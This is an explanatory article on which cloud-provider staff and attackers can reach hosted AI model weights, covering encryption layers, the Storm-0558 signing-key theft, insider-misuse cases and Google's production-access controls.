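# Cloud Provider Staff Access to Hosted AI Workloads and Model Weights

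## What a cloud provider's staff can reach

In cloud computing, a company rents out computers, storage and software that it runs in its own data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest such companies, and AI developers rent from them to serve models to the public. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for scrambling how a model is laid out in memory, describes these developers as keeping control of the software but giving up physical control of the hardware. A provider's operators are the people it employs or contracts to maintain its systems.

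Operators need rights that no customer gave them, because an engineer repairing a storage system cannot first ask everyone who has a file on it. Rights that come from running the platform are usually called privileged access. The term does not cover everything a provider's employee might do. For example, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls*, a Google employee whom a customer has added to a project as an ordinary user is not using administrative access.

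The most valuable thing an AI developer keeps within reach of a cloud provider's staff is its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer, given two other things identified by RAND (2024), an American research institute: computing power, which is cheap per word of output, and the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including through vendors and insiders. A later public dispute over the weights of Anthropic's model Claude centered on whether a cloud operator is a vendor or an insider. The US National Security Agency's *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020) had already listed malicious administrators at the provider as a threat separate from criminals and foreign states, because their position lets them read, change or destroy what customers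 store.

### The path of a weights file

Suppose a developer has a one-terabyte weights file and wants to serve the model from rented GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Encryption turns the readable file, the plaintext, into ciphertext that is useless without a key. Data can be encrypted at rest, when it sits on a disk, in transit, when it crosses a network, and in use, when a processor is working on it. Large clouds routinely encrypt data at rest and in transit, but encryption in use is much rarer.

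The file leaves the developer's computer through an encrypted connection, which ends at the provider's storage service. Under server-side encryption, the service receives the plaintext, encrypts it and writes ciphertext to disk, then decrypts it whenever someone with permission requests it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has done this automatically for every new upload to S3, its main storage service, since January 2023, according to its *Protecting data with server-side encryption*. The developer can instead encrypt the file before sending it, an option described in AWS's *Client-side and server-side encryption*, so that the storage service only ever holds ciphertext.

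Either way, the key must be stored somewhere. The standard arrangement is envelope encryption, which AWS defines as encrypting data with a data key and then encrypting the data key under another key. The second key stays in a key service, inside tamper-resistant hardware, while the encrypted data key can be stored next to the file. To open the file, a program sends the encrypted data key to the key service and gets the plaintext version back. This is convenient for large files because only the data key has to pass through the key service. However, a person who already has the ciphertext needs only the plaintext data key, typically 32 bytes, to decrypt it. AWS's *Generate data keys* therefore advises customers to remove the plaintext key from memory as soon as possible after use.

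The GPU server then fetches the file over another encrypted connection, and the weights arrive in its main memory as plaintext. A terabyte is too much for one GPU, so the software splits the weights among several, sending them over the PCIe link that connects the main processor to each GPU. Jain and colleagues point out that traffic on this link is normally unencrypted, and that the weights then stay in GPU memory as plaintext, unchanged, for as long as the model is in service.

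| Where the file is | State | Whose administrators could read it |
|---|---|---|
| On the network | Ciphertext | Nobody without the connection's keys |
| Inside the storage service | Plaintext, unless the developer encrypted it first | Storage service |
| On the storage disks | Ciphertext | Nobody without the data key |
| In the server's main memory | Plaintext | Hypervisor, firmware |
| On the link to the GPU | Normally plaintext | Hypervisor, or a technician with a tap |
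| In GPU memory | Plaintext | Anyone who controls the host's path to the GPU |

The lower half of the table is harder to address. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains that running a model requires full access to its weights. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but in 2025 they were far too slow for large models. According to NSA, when customers encrypt everything themselves, cloud administrators never see the data, but the cloud generally cannot compute on it. Client-side encryption therefore works well for an archived model but gives almost no protection once the model is running. The remaining option is confidential computing, which isolates part of a processor, and on newer hardware the GPU, from the host's owner.

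### What each layer gives away

Suppose that a provider had no special controls, so that an administrator at each layer could do whatever the layer technically allows.

A technician in the data center can pull a drive from a rack, but the data on it is encrypted, and Microsoft states that its technicians have no access to the keys. Tapping the PCIe link is more effective. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, in which a passive listener on that link reconstructed a neural network without loss from the captured traffic alone. The weights cross the link when the model starts up, so the listener has to be in place by then, though someone who can also restart the server can choose when that happens.

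Firmware is the code inside a server's components that runs before any operating system, so a person who can rewrite it can tamper with everything that loads afterward. One such component is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that staff use to restart and repair the server remotely. Providers guard against tampering with a hardware root of trust, a chip that checks the other components' code. Microsoft says that its own covers the host, the management controller and all peripherals. Attestation lets a remote party check which software a machine has loaded. The hardware signs a statement listing that software, the remote party verifies the signature, and a key service can then refuse to release the weights' key to a machine running anything unexpected.

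The hypervisor, which runs above the firmware, is the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. AWS explains that in traditional designs it works with a management system that has privileged access to the hardware. An administrator on that system can normally read a virtual machine's memory, including the weights on their way to the GPU and the data key that decrypts the stored copy. GPU memory is harder to read, but it can be done. Jain and colleagues describe an attack called TunnelS, which used altered drivers on a host to copy GPU memory during idle moments on the link while the model went on answering. AWS asserts that on its Nitro servers no person can log in to the host, read a customer's memory or read the attached disks, all of which an administrator could do on a conventional host.

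Staff can also reach workloads less noticeably through the control plane, the provider's software for creating, moving, configuring and deleting machines and storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even where operators cannot connect to a virtual machine, they may still be able to shut it down, duplicate it or reconfigure it, including its security policies. If the GPU server keeps a decrypted copy of the weights on its disk, an operator could duplicate the disk and attach the copy to another machine. Some providers also install small control programs called agents inside customers' virtual machines. An agent with administrative rights can access whatever the machine can, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving agents out.

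What staff can reach at the storage layer depends largely on which part they administer. The disks hold ciphertext, but the service in front of them handles plaintext unless the developer encrypted the file first. Deleting the file requires no key, and if someone replaces the weights with an altered set, a service that does its own encrypting will encrypt that set just as it encrypted the original.

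The sources come closest to contradicting each other on the key service. AWS states that its root keys never leave their hardware modules unencrypted and that the service gives operators no technical means of reaching customer data. Keeping the keys in hardware prevents their theft, but an intruder may only need to use a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that decryption through a key service requires authorization under a policy instead of knowledge of the key, so whoever can edit the policy can technically decrypt the weights. They also write that a provider "essentially has access" to a key service it hosts, both in the data center and over the network. Both accounts can be right, because AWS is describing what its present tools allow, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic are considering what the company that builds the tools could make them do. For weights, what the company could do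 matters more, because it usually stores the encrypted file as well.

The last layer is the identity system, which establishes who is making a request and what they may access. Every other layer relies on it. Someone who can issue valid credentials in the developer's name doesn't need to attack a hypervisor, because the storage service will decrypt the weights and deliver them, and the log will show the developer's own account. Transferring one terabyte at ten gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. RAND counted the size of frontier models as a help to defenders, since large transfers are easier to notice. That applies to transfers out to the internet, but less so inside the provider's network, where serving a popular model means constantly copying its weights to new servers.

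### Renting a machine and renting a model

How many of these layers matter depends on what the customer rents. A bare-metal server, at one end of the range, is a whole machine with no provider hypervisor on it. *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, describes customers getting direct access to the processor and memory. The NSA recommends such machines for especially sensitive work, though to protect it from other customers on the same server rather than from the provider's staff. The staff no longer have a hypervisor to go through, but they can still reach the building, the control plane, the identity system and possibly the firmware.

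Managed model services, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry, are at the other end. The provider runs the serving software itself, so it has the weights from the start, and customers only send prompts and receive answers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock runs each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter. This protects customers' prompts from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from inspecting the machines that hold its weights.

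Customers who train their own version of a model are in a similar position. Microsoft encrypts such models at rest "when not deployed for inferencing". On Bedrock, customers can supply their own key, which gives them some control over it, but according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, the service then receives a standing grant to decrypt the model with that key.

Managed services also permit staff to read prompts in some cases. On Foundry, when automated checks flag possible abuse, authorized Microsoft employees may read the prompts and answers concerned after a team manager approves the request. Customers can apply for an exemption from human review. Amazon advertises Bedrock as having "zero operator access", a design in which operators have no technical means to log in to a host or read customer data, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes that promise subject to exceptions.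 The largest exception covers Anthropic's newest public models. As of late 2026, according to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock keeps all prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and AWS may have people review them. Some large customers can get an exemption, but all others must agree to the review before they can use the models. AWS presents the review as Anthropic's condition. None of these reviews involve the model weights.

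### Who holds the rights

A cloud provider's staff differ widely in what they can reach. Support engineers answer customers' tickets, and Google Cloud limits them to data directly related to the ticket. AWS says its support staff have no access to customer data, and it lets customers disable the roles those staff use. Site reliability engineers, who keep services running and repair them, are a greater concern because a serious enough fault may require access to almost anything. Providers limit their access with just-in-time access, in which an engineer has no elevated rights by default, requests them for one task, and loses them automatically after a set time. Microsoft describes its engineers as having "Zero Standing Access" to customer content.

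Developers who write the platform's code fit this scheme badly. They may never log in to a production machine, but their code runs there with all the rights of the service it belongs to. A few lines added to the storage service could copy plaintext as it passes through, without anyone requesting temporary access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list malicious code planted at a vendor, including in hypervisors, among the risks that the sealed hardware of confidential computing inherits. Developers are restrained by a rule that someone else must review and approve each change. This is a form of multi-party authorization, which requires a second person's consent for a sensitive action.

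Contractors can hold any of these jobs. Google uses outside support vendors and says it assesses their security first. Executives usually have no valuable technical access themselves, but they can direct people who do, and they can change the rules. AWS has separate teams run its access controls and its monitoring so that no individual or group can subvert both. This is a real obstacle to a rogue engineer, but less of one to somebody senior enough to manage both teams.

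An outsider who steals an employee's credentials has the same reach as that employee at every layer, because the provider's systems treat the outsider as the employee. Background checks and the fear of dismissal, which discourage real employees, don't stop such an outsider. Just-in-time access helps because a stolen account has few rights until someone grants it more. The hardware security tokens that AWS requires its operators to use also help, because a password alone is not enough to log in.

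### Preventing, approving and recording

The controls on all these people work in three ways. Some remove the technical means of access, as when a server has no login for operators or the developer encrypts a file before upload. Others require approval from a colleague, a manager or the customer. Google's tools check an engineer's stated justification against a support ticket and the engineer's role, and may also require a second qualified employee's approval. A service that asks the customer for approval is called a lockbox. The rest only log what an operator did, and some providers share part of that log with the customer.

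Prevention is the strongest of these measures where it actually blocks staff, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that outsiders can hardly check whether it does. Microsoft also cautions that settings which block operators can limit a service's functions or the company's ability to provide support. Requiring approval leaves staff with the technical means of access and depends on the approver's judgment. Google Cloud says that accessing customer data without involving another person is "extremely difficult" for its staff, which does not rule it out.

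Logging protects some kinds of data much better than others. If an operator deletes a file, the customer can use the log to find out what happened and restore the file from a backup. But if an operator copies the weights, the customer can't get the copy back, even if the log identifies the right person within minutes. The threat of being identified might deter an employee who has a career to lose, but it would do little to deter an intruder abroad who is using that employee's account.

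## Compromise and misuse inside the provider: the 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service for businesses, by forging the credentials Microsoft uses to recognize users. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and describes it as based in China and interested in espionage. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security directed to investigate the case.

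The hackers entered mailboxes at 22 organizations, as well as 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They are not known to have targeted AI models, but they got in through the provider's identity system, which also controls who can download model weights.

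### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to a cloud service, an authentication server checks the password and any second factor, then issues a token. The token is a short piece of data that contains the user's identity, what the token can be used for, and when it expires. The mail server checks only the token and never receives the password.

To make tokens hard to fake, the authentication server uses a private key to compute a digital signature from each token's contents. Other servers use a matching public key to check the signature, but that key cannot create one. Changing even one letter of the token makes the signature invalid. According to Sophos, a security company, this means the servers do not have to share a constantly updated list of valid tokens.

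A thief with the private key can write any user's name into a token, sign it and present it from anywhere. The thief needs neither a password nor a second factor, because the token certifies that the user has already logged in. The authentication server didn't issue the forged token, so it has no record of it.

Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Business accounts belong to a separate identity system, now called Entra, which has its own keys, so Exchange Online should have rejected tokens signed with a consumer key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it didn't. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing both systems' public keys at a common address to support applications that serve both kinds of account. A server using that address had to check that the signature matched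 a published key and that the key was valid for that kind of account. Microsoft's code libraries did only the first check. When the mail system switched to the common address in 2022, its developers assumed that the libraries did both. From then on, the mail system accepted tokens for business mailboxes that were signed with the consumer key.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. But staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. It also had no automatic system to alert the responsible teams to the age of active keys. The key therefore still worked in 2023, when it was seven years old, and could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

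### Why customers' permissions made no difference

A customer's permissions are rules such as "this user may read this mailbox" or "this account may download this file". These rules all depend on the provider identifying users correctly. Someone with the provider's signing key can pose as any user with permission and get that user's access. Even if the State Department had restricted every mailbox to its owner, the hackers would still have gotten in by posing as the owners.

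The same would hold for model weights on any cloud whose storage service accepts tokens of this kind. The service would decrypt the weights for the thief as it does for the developer, and a key service that accepted the same tokens would be just as exposed. Controls on the provider's staff, such as just-in-time access and lockboxes, would not help either, because they respond to an operator's request and no operator made one here.

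It is less certain how much further this key could have reached. Microsoft told the Board it was confident that the intrusion affected only Exchange Online. But the Board found that the key could also have opened other applications that rely on Microsoft's logins, some because they accept consumer accounts by design and others because they made a similar validation mistake. Wiz, a cloud security company, had reached a similar conclusion in July 2023. Microsoft believes that the hackers chose few targets to lower the risk of detection, which would mean that the damage was limited largely by their own caution.

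### How the State Department noticed

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department. On June 15, 2023, the department's security team saw anomalies in access to its mail. The next day, the team received several alerts from a rule it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which analyzed a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. Over three years of dealing with odd mailbox activity, the team had learned which applications normally read the department's mail, so it could spot departures from the pattern. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16.

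State had the log only because it had bought a more expensive license, G5, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought. The Cyber Safety Review Board also heard that few organizations analyzed the log in detail, because it is so large, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

The log would have revealed the hackers elsewhere too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reproduced their downloads with tokens it had generated itself, and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. But Microsoft had not collected those entries for customers without the license, so it could not supply them afterward. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken data on June 21, but audit logs it provided later showed access from June 6. British investigators could not verify Microsoft's claims about earlier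 activity because the British victims also lacked the enhanced logs.

Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not discover until June 26 that someone was signing tokens with its own key. Once it had revoked the key, any further use of it had to be malicious, which helped investigators trace the group's activity. Telling the victims was harder. Bacon thought the email prompting him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link, but a new password does not stop someone who can forge tokens.

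### What Microsoft never established

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. One involved a quantum computer able to break the cryptography, and another involved an insider who took the key when Microsoft created it. In September 2023 the company published the explanation it considered most probable. In this account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory, which still contained the key because of a timing error. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account.

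The group had compromised the account of an engineer who joined Microsoft through its 2020 purchase of Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes that the hackers had infected the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then issued the engineer corporate credentials, and between April and August 2021 the hackers used a captured token to enter its corporate network, where they looked for documents about identity systems and the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

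But Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the key. According to the Board, the company realized soon after publishing its explanation that the account was inaccurate, acknowledged this to the Board in November 2023, and corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions. The corrected post's "leading hypothesis" is still that key material left the signing system through operational errors and that the hackers then reached it through a compromised engineering account. Microsoft has no logs of the theft, which it attributes to its retention policies. In April 2025, its *Securing our future* still referred only to the methods "we suspect the actor used".

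It is also unknown whether the hackers took other keys. Microsoft's investigation found no evidence of a malicious insider, and the company considers one unlikely. That is plausible given the group's history, but the investigation did not rule out an insider, because it could not prove that the hackers got the key another way.

### What Microsoft changed

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on a comparison with other providers, several of which had redesigned their identity systems after Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Industry researchers link that campaign to Storm-0558.

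Google records as many of its tokens as possible in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry there, even if its signature is valid. AWS gives customers separate keys for their users and roles, and has them sign each request so that the signature authorizes only that action. Oracle gives each customer its own pair of keys, so no single key signs for everyone. The Board recommended that all providers adopt these or equivalent measures.

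In November 2023, Microsoft announced a remedial program, the Secure Future Initiative. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* reported that, under the program, Microsoft had moved the signing keys to hardware security modules, which also replace the keys automatically. By April 2025, Microsoft had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential computing. The most detailed later figures on signing keys are on a Microsoft progress page summarizing the company's November 2025 report.

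| Weakness in 2023 | Remedy recommended by the Board | Progress reported by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, then stopped | Frequent automatic replacement, for example monthly | Automatic since 2024 |
| Insufficient protection of key material | Isolated storage, in dedicated hardware where feasible | Keys in hardware modules; about 95% of Entra signing machines on confidential computing |
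| Servers accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued | A record of each token issued, checked at access | "High coverage for critical tokens" |
| One key signed for all consumer accounts | Separate keys for each customer | Keys divided up for "many key types" |
| Different libraries checked tokens in different ways | One common set of libraries | Standard libraries check more than 94% of Entra tokens within Microsoft |
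| Missing or expired logs | Key-system logs kept for the key's active life plus at least two years | Two-year retention policy; over 72% of services fully meet the logging standard |

In the program's latest results, from July 2026, three objectives had reached their target state, three were nearing completion and twelve had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) had listed five of 28 objectives as nearing completion and none as finished. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods now cover 99.97% of the company's user-device pairs. It puts the isolation of credentials across internal boundaries at 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. Without this isolation, hackers who steal a credential in one part of Microsoft's systems could use it to enter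 another.

These changes address the known mistakes, and several would also restrain Microsoft's own staff. But someone who controlled the signing service could have it sign a false token, and a database of issued tokens would then list it as genuine. Microsoft reported the percentages itself, and customers have no obvious way to check them. High coverage is only partly reassuring, because in 2023 one old key and one missing check were enough to let the attackers in. The Board wanted CISA to verify each year which of these practices the major providers follow, and to publish the results.

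### Misuse by employees

Storm-0558 was, as far as anyone knows, a group of outsiders who had to forge their access to customer accounts. A provider's employees already have some of that access through their jobs. The clearest documented case of an employee abusing it dates from 2010, when Google dismissed David Barksdale, an engineer who had used his position in a technical group to get into the accounts of four minors. Vice's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*, citing earlier reporting by Gawker, recounts that he looked at a 15-year-old boy's call logs, and at contact lists and chat transcripts. He also unblocked himself from the account of a teenager who had cut off contact.

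According to a leaked document described in CPO Magazine's *Leaked Documents Indicate Google Fired Dozens for Data Misuse*, Google dismissed 36 employees over security issues in 2020. The person who supplied the document gave figures of 26 for 2019 and 18 for 2018. The article puts the dismissals at about 0.04% of the workforce a year.

Most of these cases probably didn't involve customers. In 2020, 86% of the allegations included mishandling confidential information, such as passing internal material to outsiders. Another 10%, down from 13% in 2019, concerned misuse of systems, which includes reading, changing or deleting the data of users or other employees without authorization. These figures don't show how many people Google dismissed for reading customers' data, because they are shares of allegations and the category combines users with employees. Google told Vice that most of the cases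 involved corporate information and that the number of violations was consistently low.

In the best-known recent case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took more than 2,000 pages of the company's own confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes the material as covering the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. Prosecutors said that within weeks of the first thefts, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. He was later founding his own company in China, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

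Ding uploaded the files to his personal account on Google Cloud. This may have helped him avoid detection, since traffic from Google's offices to Google's own cloud is normal. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, he was still working at Google in December 2023, eight months after the uploads ended.

The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced the conviction of Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of espionage and seven of trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government, or knew that he would. The judge upheld the theft counts but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After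 IP Theft Trial*. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing. The US State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

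Nothing in the case suggests that Ding accessed customer data. The case still matters to customers because if disorganized copying could go on for 11 months, a careful employee might take more. Documents about how a provider's AI infrastructure works could also help someone plan an attack on it. But a one-terabyte weights file is far larger than 2,000 pages of documents and would be harder to move unnoticed.

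### Why Capital One was a different kind of breach

In 2019, Paige Thompson, a former engineer at Amazon's cloud division, stole data that Capital One, an American bank, stored with AWS. Thompson had left the division in 2016, though people sometimes count the theft as an insider attack on a cloud. According to the criminal complaint US prosecutors filed that year, Thompson got in through a misconfigured firewall on a server in the bank's part of the cloud. Commands sent through the firewall returned credentials for a role in the bank's own account, and that role had permission to list and copy the bank's stored files. The files held information on roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

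The attack used no operator account, no internal tool and no secret belonging to AWS, so any outsider who found the misconfigured firewall could have done the same, though experience at Amazon may have helped Thompson recognize the weakness. The bank could also have prevented or limited the theft by configuring the firewall correctly or giving the role fewer permissions, whereas the victims of Storm-0558 had no equivalent setting to change.

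### How often it happens

These few cases are weak evidence of how common misuse is. The number of publicly known cases depends on what share of misuse is detected and what share of detected cases becomes public, and neither share is known. If half of all misuse were detected and a tenth of that became public, there would be twenty actual cases for every publicly known one.

Both shares depend mainly on the providers, which run the systems, keep most of the logs and investigate their own staff. Google told Vice that it reports the number and outcome of its investigations to employees, but the public learned of the dismissal figures through a leak and of Ding's case through a prosecution. One customer discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion because it had paid for a log and written its own rule to analyze it. The figure of 22 organizations comes from Microsoft, because only Microsoft could identify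 most of the victims.

No large provider appears to have disclosed a case in 2025 or 2026 in which an employee copied a customer's model weights. This is weak evidence that such thefts are rare. A stolen frontier model might well turn up and prompt an investigation, but a government that stole one would have good reason to keep quiet, and the provider might never notice the theft.

The theft showed that a compromise of the provider can reach many customers at once, and that the provider may be unable to explain it even after months of work. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers log every access to customers' business data, including the provider's own access, keep the logs for at least six months, and let customers see them at no extra charge. Someone would still have to read those logs closely, as the State Department's analysts did.

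## Google's internal rules for production access

Google's engineers run the company's live systems, which they call production, and some of those systems hold customers' files. Google (2019) uses the term "insider risk" for both employees who abuse their access, as David Barksdale did, and outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. Google has described its defenses in unusual detail in a book on security engineering, technical papers and its engineers' talks, but outsiders cannot easily check how strictly the company follows its rules.

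### Zero Touch Prod

The main rule is meant to prevent accidents as much as theft. In their talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) of Google described how site reliability engineers (SREs) might shut down the wrong group of servers because of a typo, or delete data on every machine with a hasty script. A malicious engineer could do the same. The speakers also calculated that if each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, a team of 14 has less than a 1.4% chance of at least one such outage. For a hundred such teams, or 1,400 engineers, the chance is more than 75%.

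Under Zero Touch Prod, every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an emergency route that leaves a record. The emergency route, called break-glass access, skips the normal approval steps.

Google's security engineering book estimates that the rule could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages the company evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google got this figure by classifying a sample of its reports on past outages and extrapolating to the rest. The figure doesn't cover data theft, for which Google does not appear to have published an equivalent. That would be much harder to estimate because undetected thefts go unreported.

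Much of the system depends on safe proxies, programs that sit between engineers and servers. To stop a running job, for example, an engineer sends the command to a proxy, which logs it and checks whether the engineer belongs to a group that may issue it. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy then waits for approval from someone in a second group, such as the administrators' leads, before running it and returning the result. Harmless commands, such as listing how much of a resource a service uses, can run without approval. Except in emergencies, the servers reject administrative commands that don't come through a proxy.

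An attacker could try to take over the proxy. Google reduces that risk by having the proxy act on behalf of whoever sent the command, so it has no high privileges of its own.

Beekley and Bird (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, described how their team at Google chooses among these routes. The team uses automation where it can, then tools that guide a person through fixed steps, then individual commands that a colleague approves, and finally break-glass access. Each approval allows one use of one command. After the team began enforcing this order as policy, its use of peer-approved commands fell by half from the year before, and nobody on the team had standing access that they could use alone. Some tasks aren't worth automating. For example, the team replaces one unusual set of credentials by hand, with a colleague's approval, because automation would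 save only a couple of hours a year. Beekley and Bird cautioned that other Google teams may work differently.

It is less clear how widely the strictest rules apply. Google wrote in June 2024 that its foundational services, such as identity management, require a second person's approval even for emergency access. The strictest rules also covered Borg, the system that assigns programs to machines, and customer products including Cloud SQL and Filestore, but Google was still working to extend them to other services. Google gave examples instead of a complete list, so a developer could not tell whether the rules covered every service that handled the developer's model weights.

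### Binary Authorization for Borg

Engineers who are kept off the servers may still be able to read customer data if they can choose which programs run there. A storage service has to be able to read customers' files, so anyone who can start a program under that service's identity can read them too. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check meant to prevent this. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), of Google Cloud, still presented the check as the company's way of verifying where its code comes from.

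A change to the storage service would go through these steps:

1. An engineer writes the change and at least one other engineer reviews it. The service's owners must approve it.
2. An isolated build system turns the source code into a program that a computer can run, known as a binary. It also signs a certificate that lists the source code, the build settings and a cryptographic fingerprint of the binary. Anyone who alters the binary afterward invalidates the signature.
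3. The build system packages the binary, and someone responsible for running the service submits it to Borg with its settings. Colleagues must review the settings too, because a changed setting could send data to the wrong place just as changed code could.
4. Borg's central controller compares the job with a policy written by the service's owners. By default, the code and settings must come from Google's shared repository, where changes normally need review, and the binary must be traceable to its source.
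5. If the job passes, the controller gives it a cryptographic certificate of identity. The program presents this certificate to other services, which use it to decide what data the program may have.

Even an employee who deploys the storage service can't start a program they wrote themselves under its identity, because Borg doesn't issue the certificate. The policies are also code, so an engineer needs a reviewer to loosen one. Google rechecks running jobs at least once a day, but if it finds a problem, it only notifies the service's owners.

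Google lists several gaps in the check. Services without sensitive data can run under looser policies or with the check turned off, and in rare cases other services get an exception. Google often lacks the same review controls for every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses. It also considers human review before deployment unsuitable for some work, notably the iterative development of machine-learning code, where it relies on alternative controls that it does not name. Even where the check fully applies, it establishes only that somebody approved the code, and that reviewer may not have understood it.

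### Four ways to read a customer's file

Suppose that an engineer on the storage team wants to read a particular customer's file, which might contain a model's weights.

Logging in to a server is the most direct form of production access, but most Google staff can no longer do it. A few low-level infrastructure teams can still open a session and type any command if a colleague approves, and Google logs the whole session. An engineer could instead request temporary membership in the storage service's role, which would let them read any data the role owns. This also needs a colleague's approval and typically lasts less than a day. After approval, the main remaining protection is the log. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many session-recording tools, and that even a full transcript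 can be hard to audit.

A support tool gives narrower access. Barrett and colleagues describe tools that require a case number and check that the data belongs to the customer who opened the case. An engineer with a genuine case from the right customer may still be able to see the data, and the log entry will look legitimate. But Czapiński and Wolafka note that a proxy can also limit how much data a person reads in a given time, which would hinder the theft of a terabyte of weights much more than a look at a few emails.

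The engineer could also add a few lines of code that copies data to the storage service. Binary Authorization blocks the new version unless a colleague approves it, so the engineer would have to disguise the lines as something useful. If the disguise worked, the copying would look like normal operation of the service. The customer would probably see nothing, because the logs that customers receive leave out access by Google's standard automated systems, according to Google's *Access Transparency exclusions*. Google keeps the source code for at least 18 months, which would help investigators find the author if anyone became suspicious in time.

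In an emergency, engineers can override Binary Authorization and run code that nobody has reviewed. They have to give a reason, and the system logs a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies both the service's team and Google's central security team. On Beekley and Bird's team, someone from a separate group follows up on every override to ask whether there was a good reason for it. Google would therefore probably catch an engineer who used an override to steal a file, but perhaps only after the theft.

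Google allows one exception to its rule that nobody may log in to a production machine alone. If staff are locked out of their systems, someone can get back in with keys that the company stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google also logs these sessions in full.

### How much a second person helps

Logging in and changing the code both require a colleague's approval, which can reduce the risk from a single malicious engineer. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 engineers, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%.

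Now suppose that the engineers work in 50 teams of 20, and that stealing a file takes two malicious people from the same team. Each team has 190 possible pairs, for a total of 9,500. The chance that both members of a given pair are malicious is 1 in 100 million, so the chance that at least one such pair exists is about 0.01%. Requiring a second person makes the risk about a thousand times smaller.

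The share of malicious engineers is unknown, and Google's leaked dismissal figures don't measure it, because most of those cases probably didn't involve customers.

The calculation assumes that honest colleagues always refuse a bad request. If one engineer in 20 instead approves anything without reading it, the chance that at least one of a malicious engineer's 19 teammates is careless is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. A malicious engineer who knows which teammate to ask then needs no accomplice, so the overall risk goes back up to about 6% and most of the benefit is lost.

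It also assumes that engineers turn malicious independently, but teammates share a manager and perhaps a grievance, and someone who bribes or threatens one may well approach another. If a malicious engineer's teammates each had a 1 in 100 chance of being malicious too, the risk of a colluding pair would be roughly 1%, a hundred times higher than before.

Honest people can also give in to pressure. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer might not feel comfortable refusing a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They write that the system is "of little value" if people cannot say no. They suggest letting approvers refer requests to a security team afterward, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

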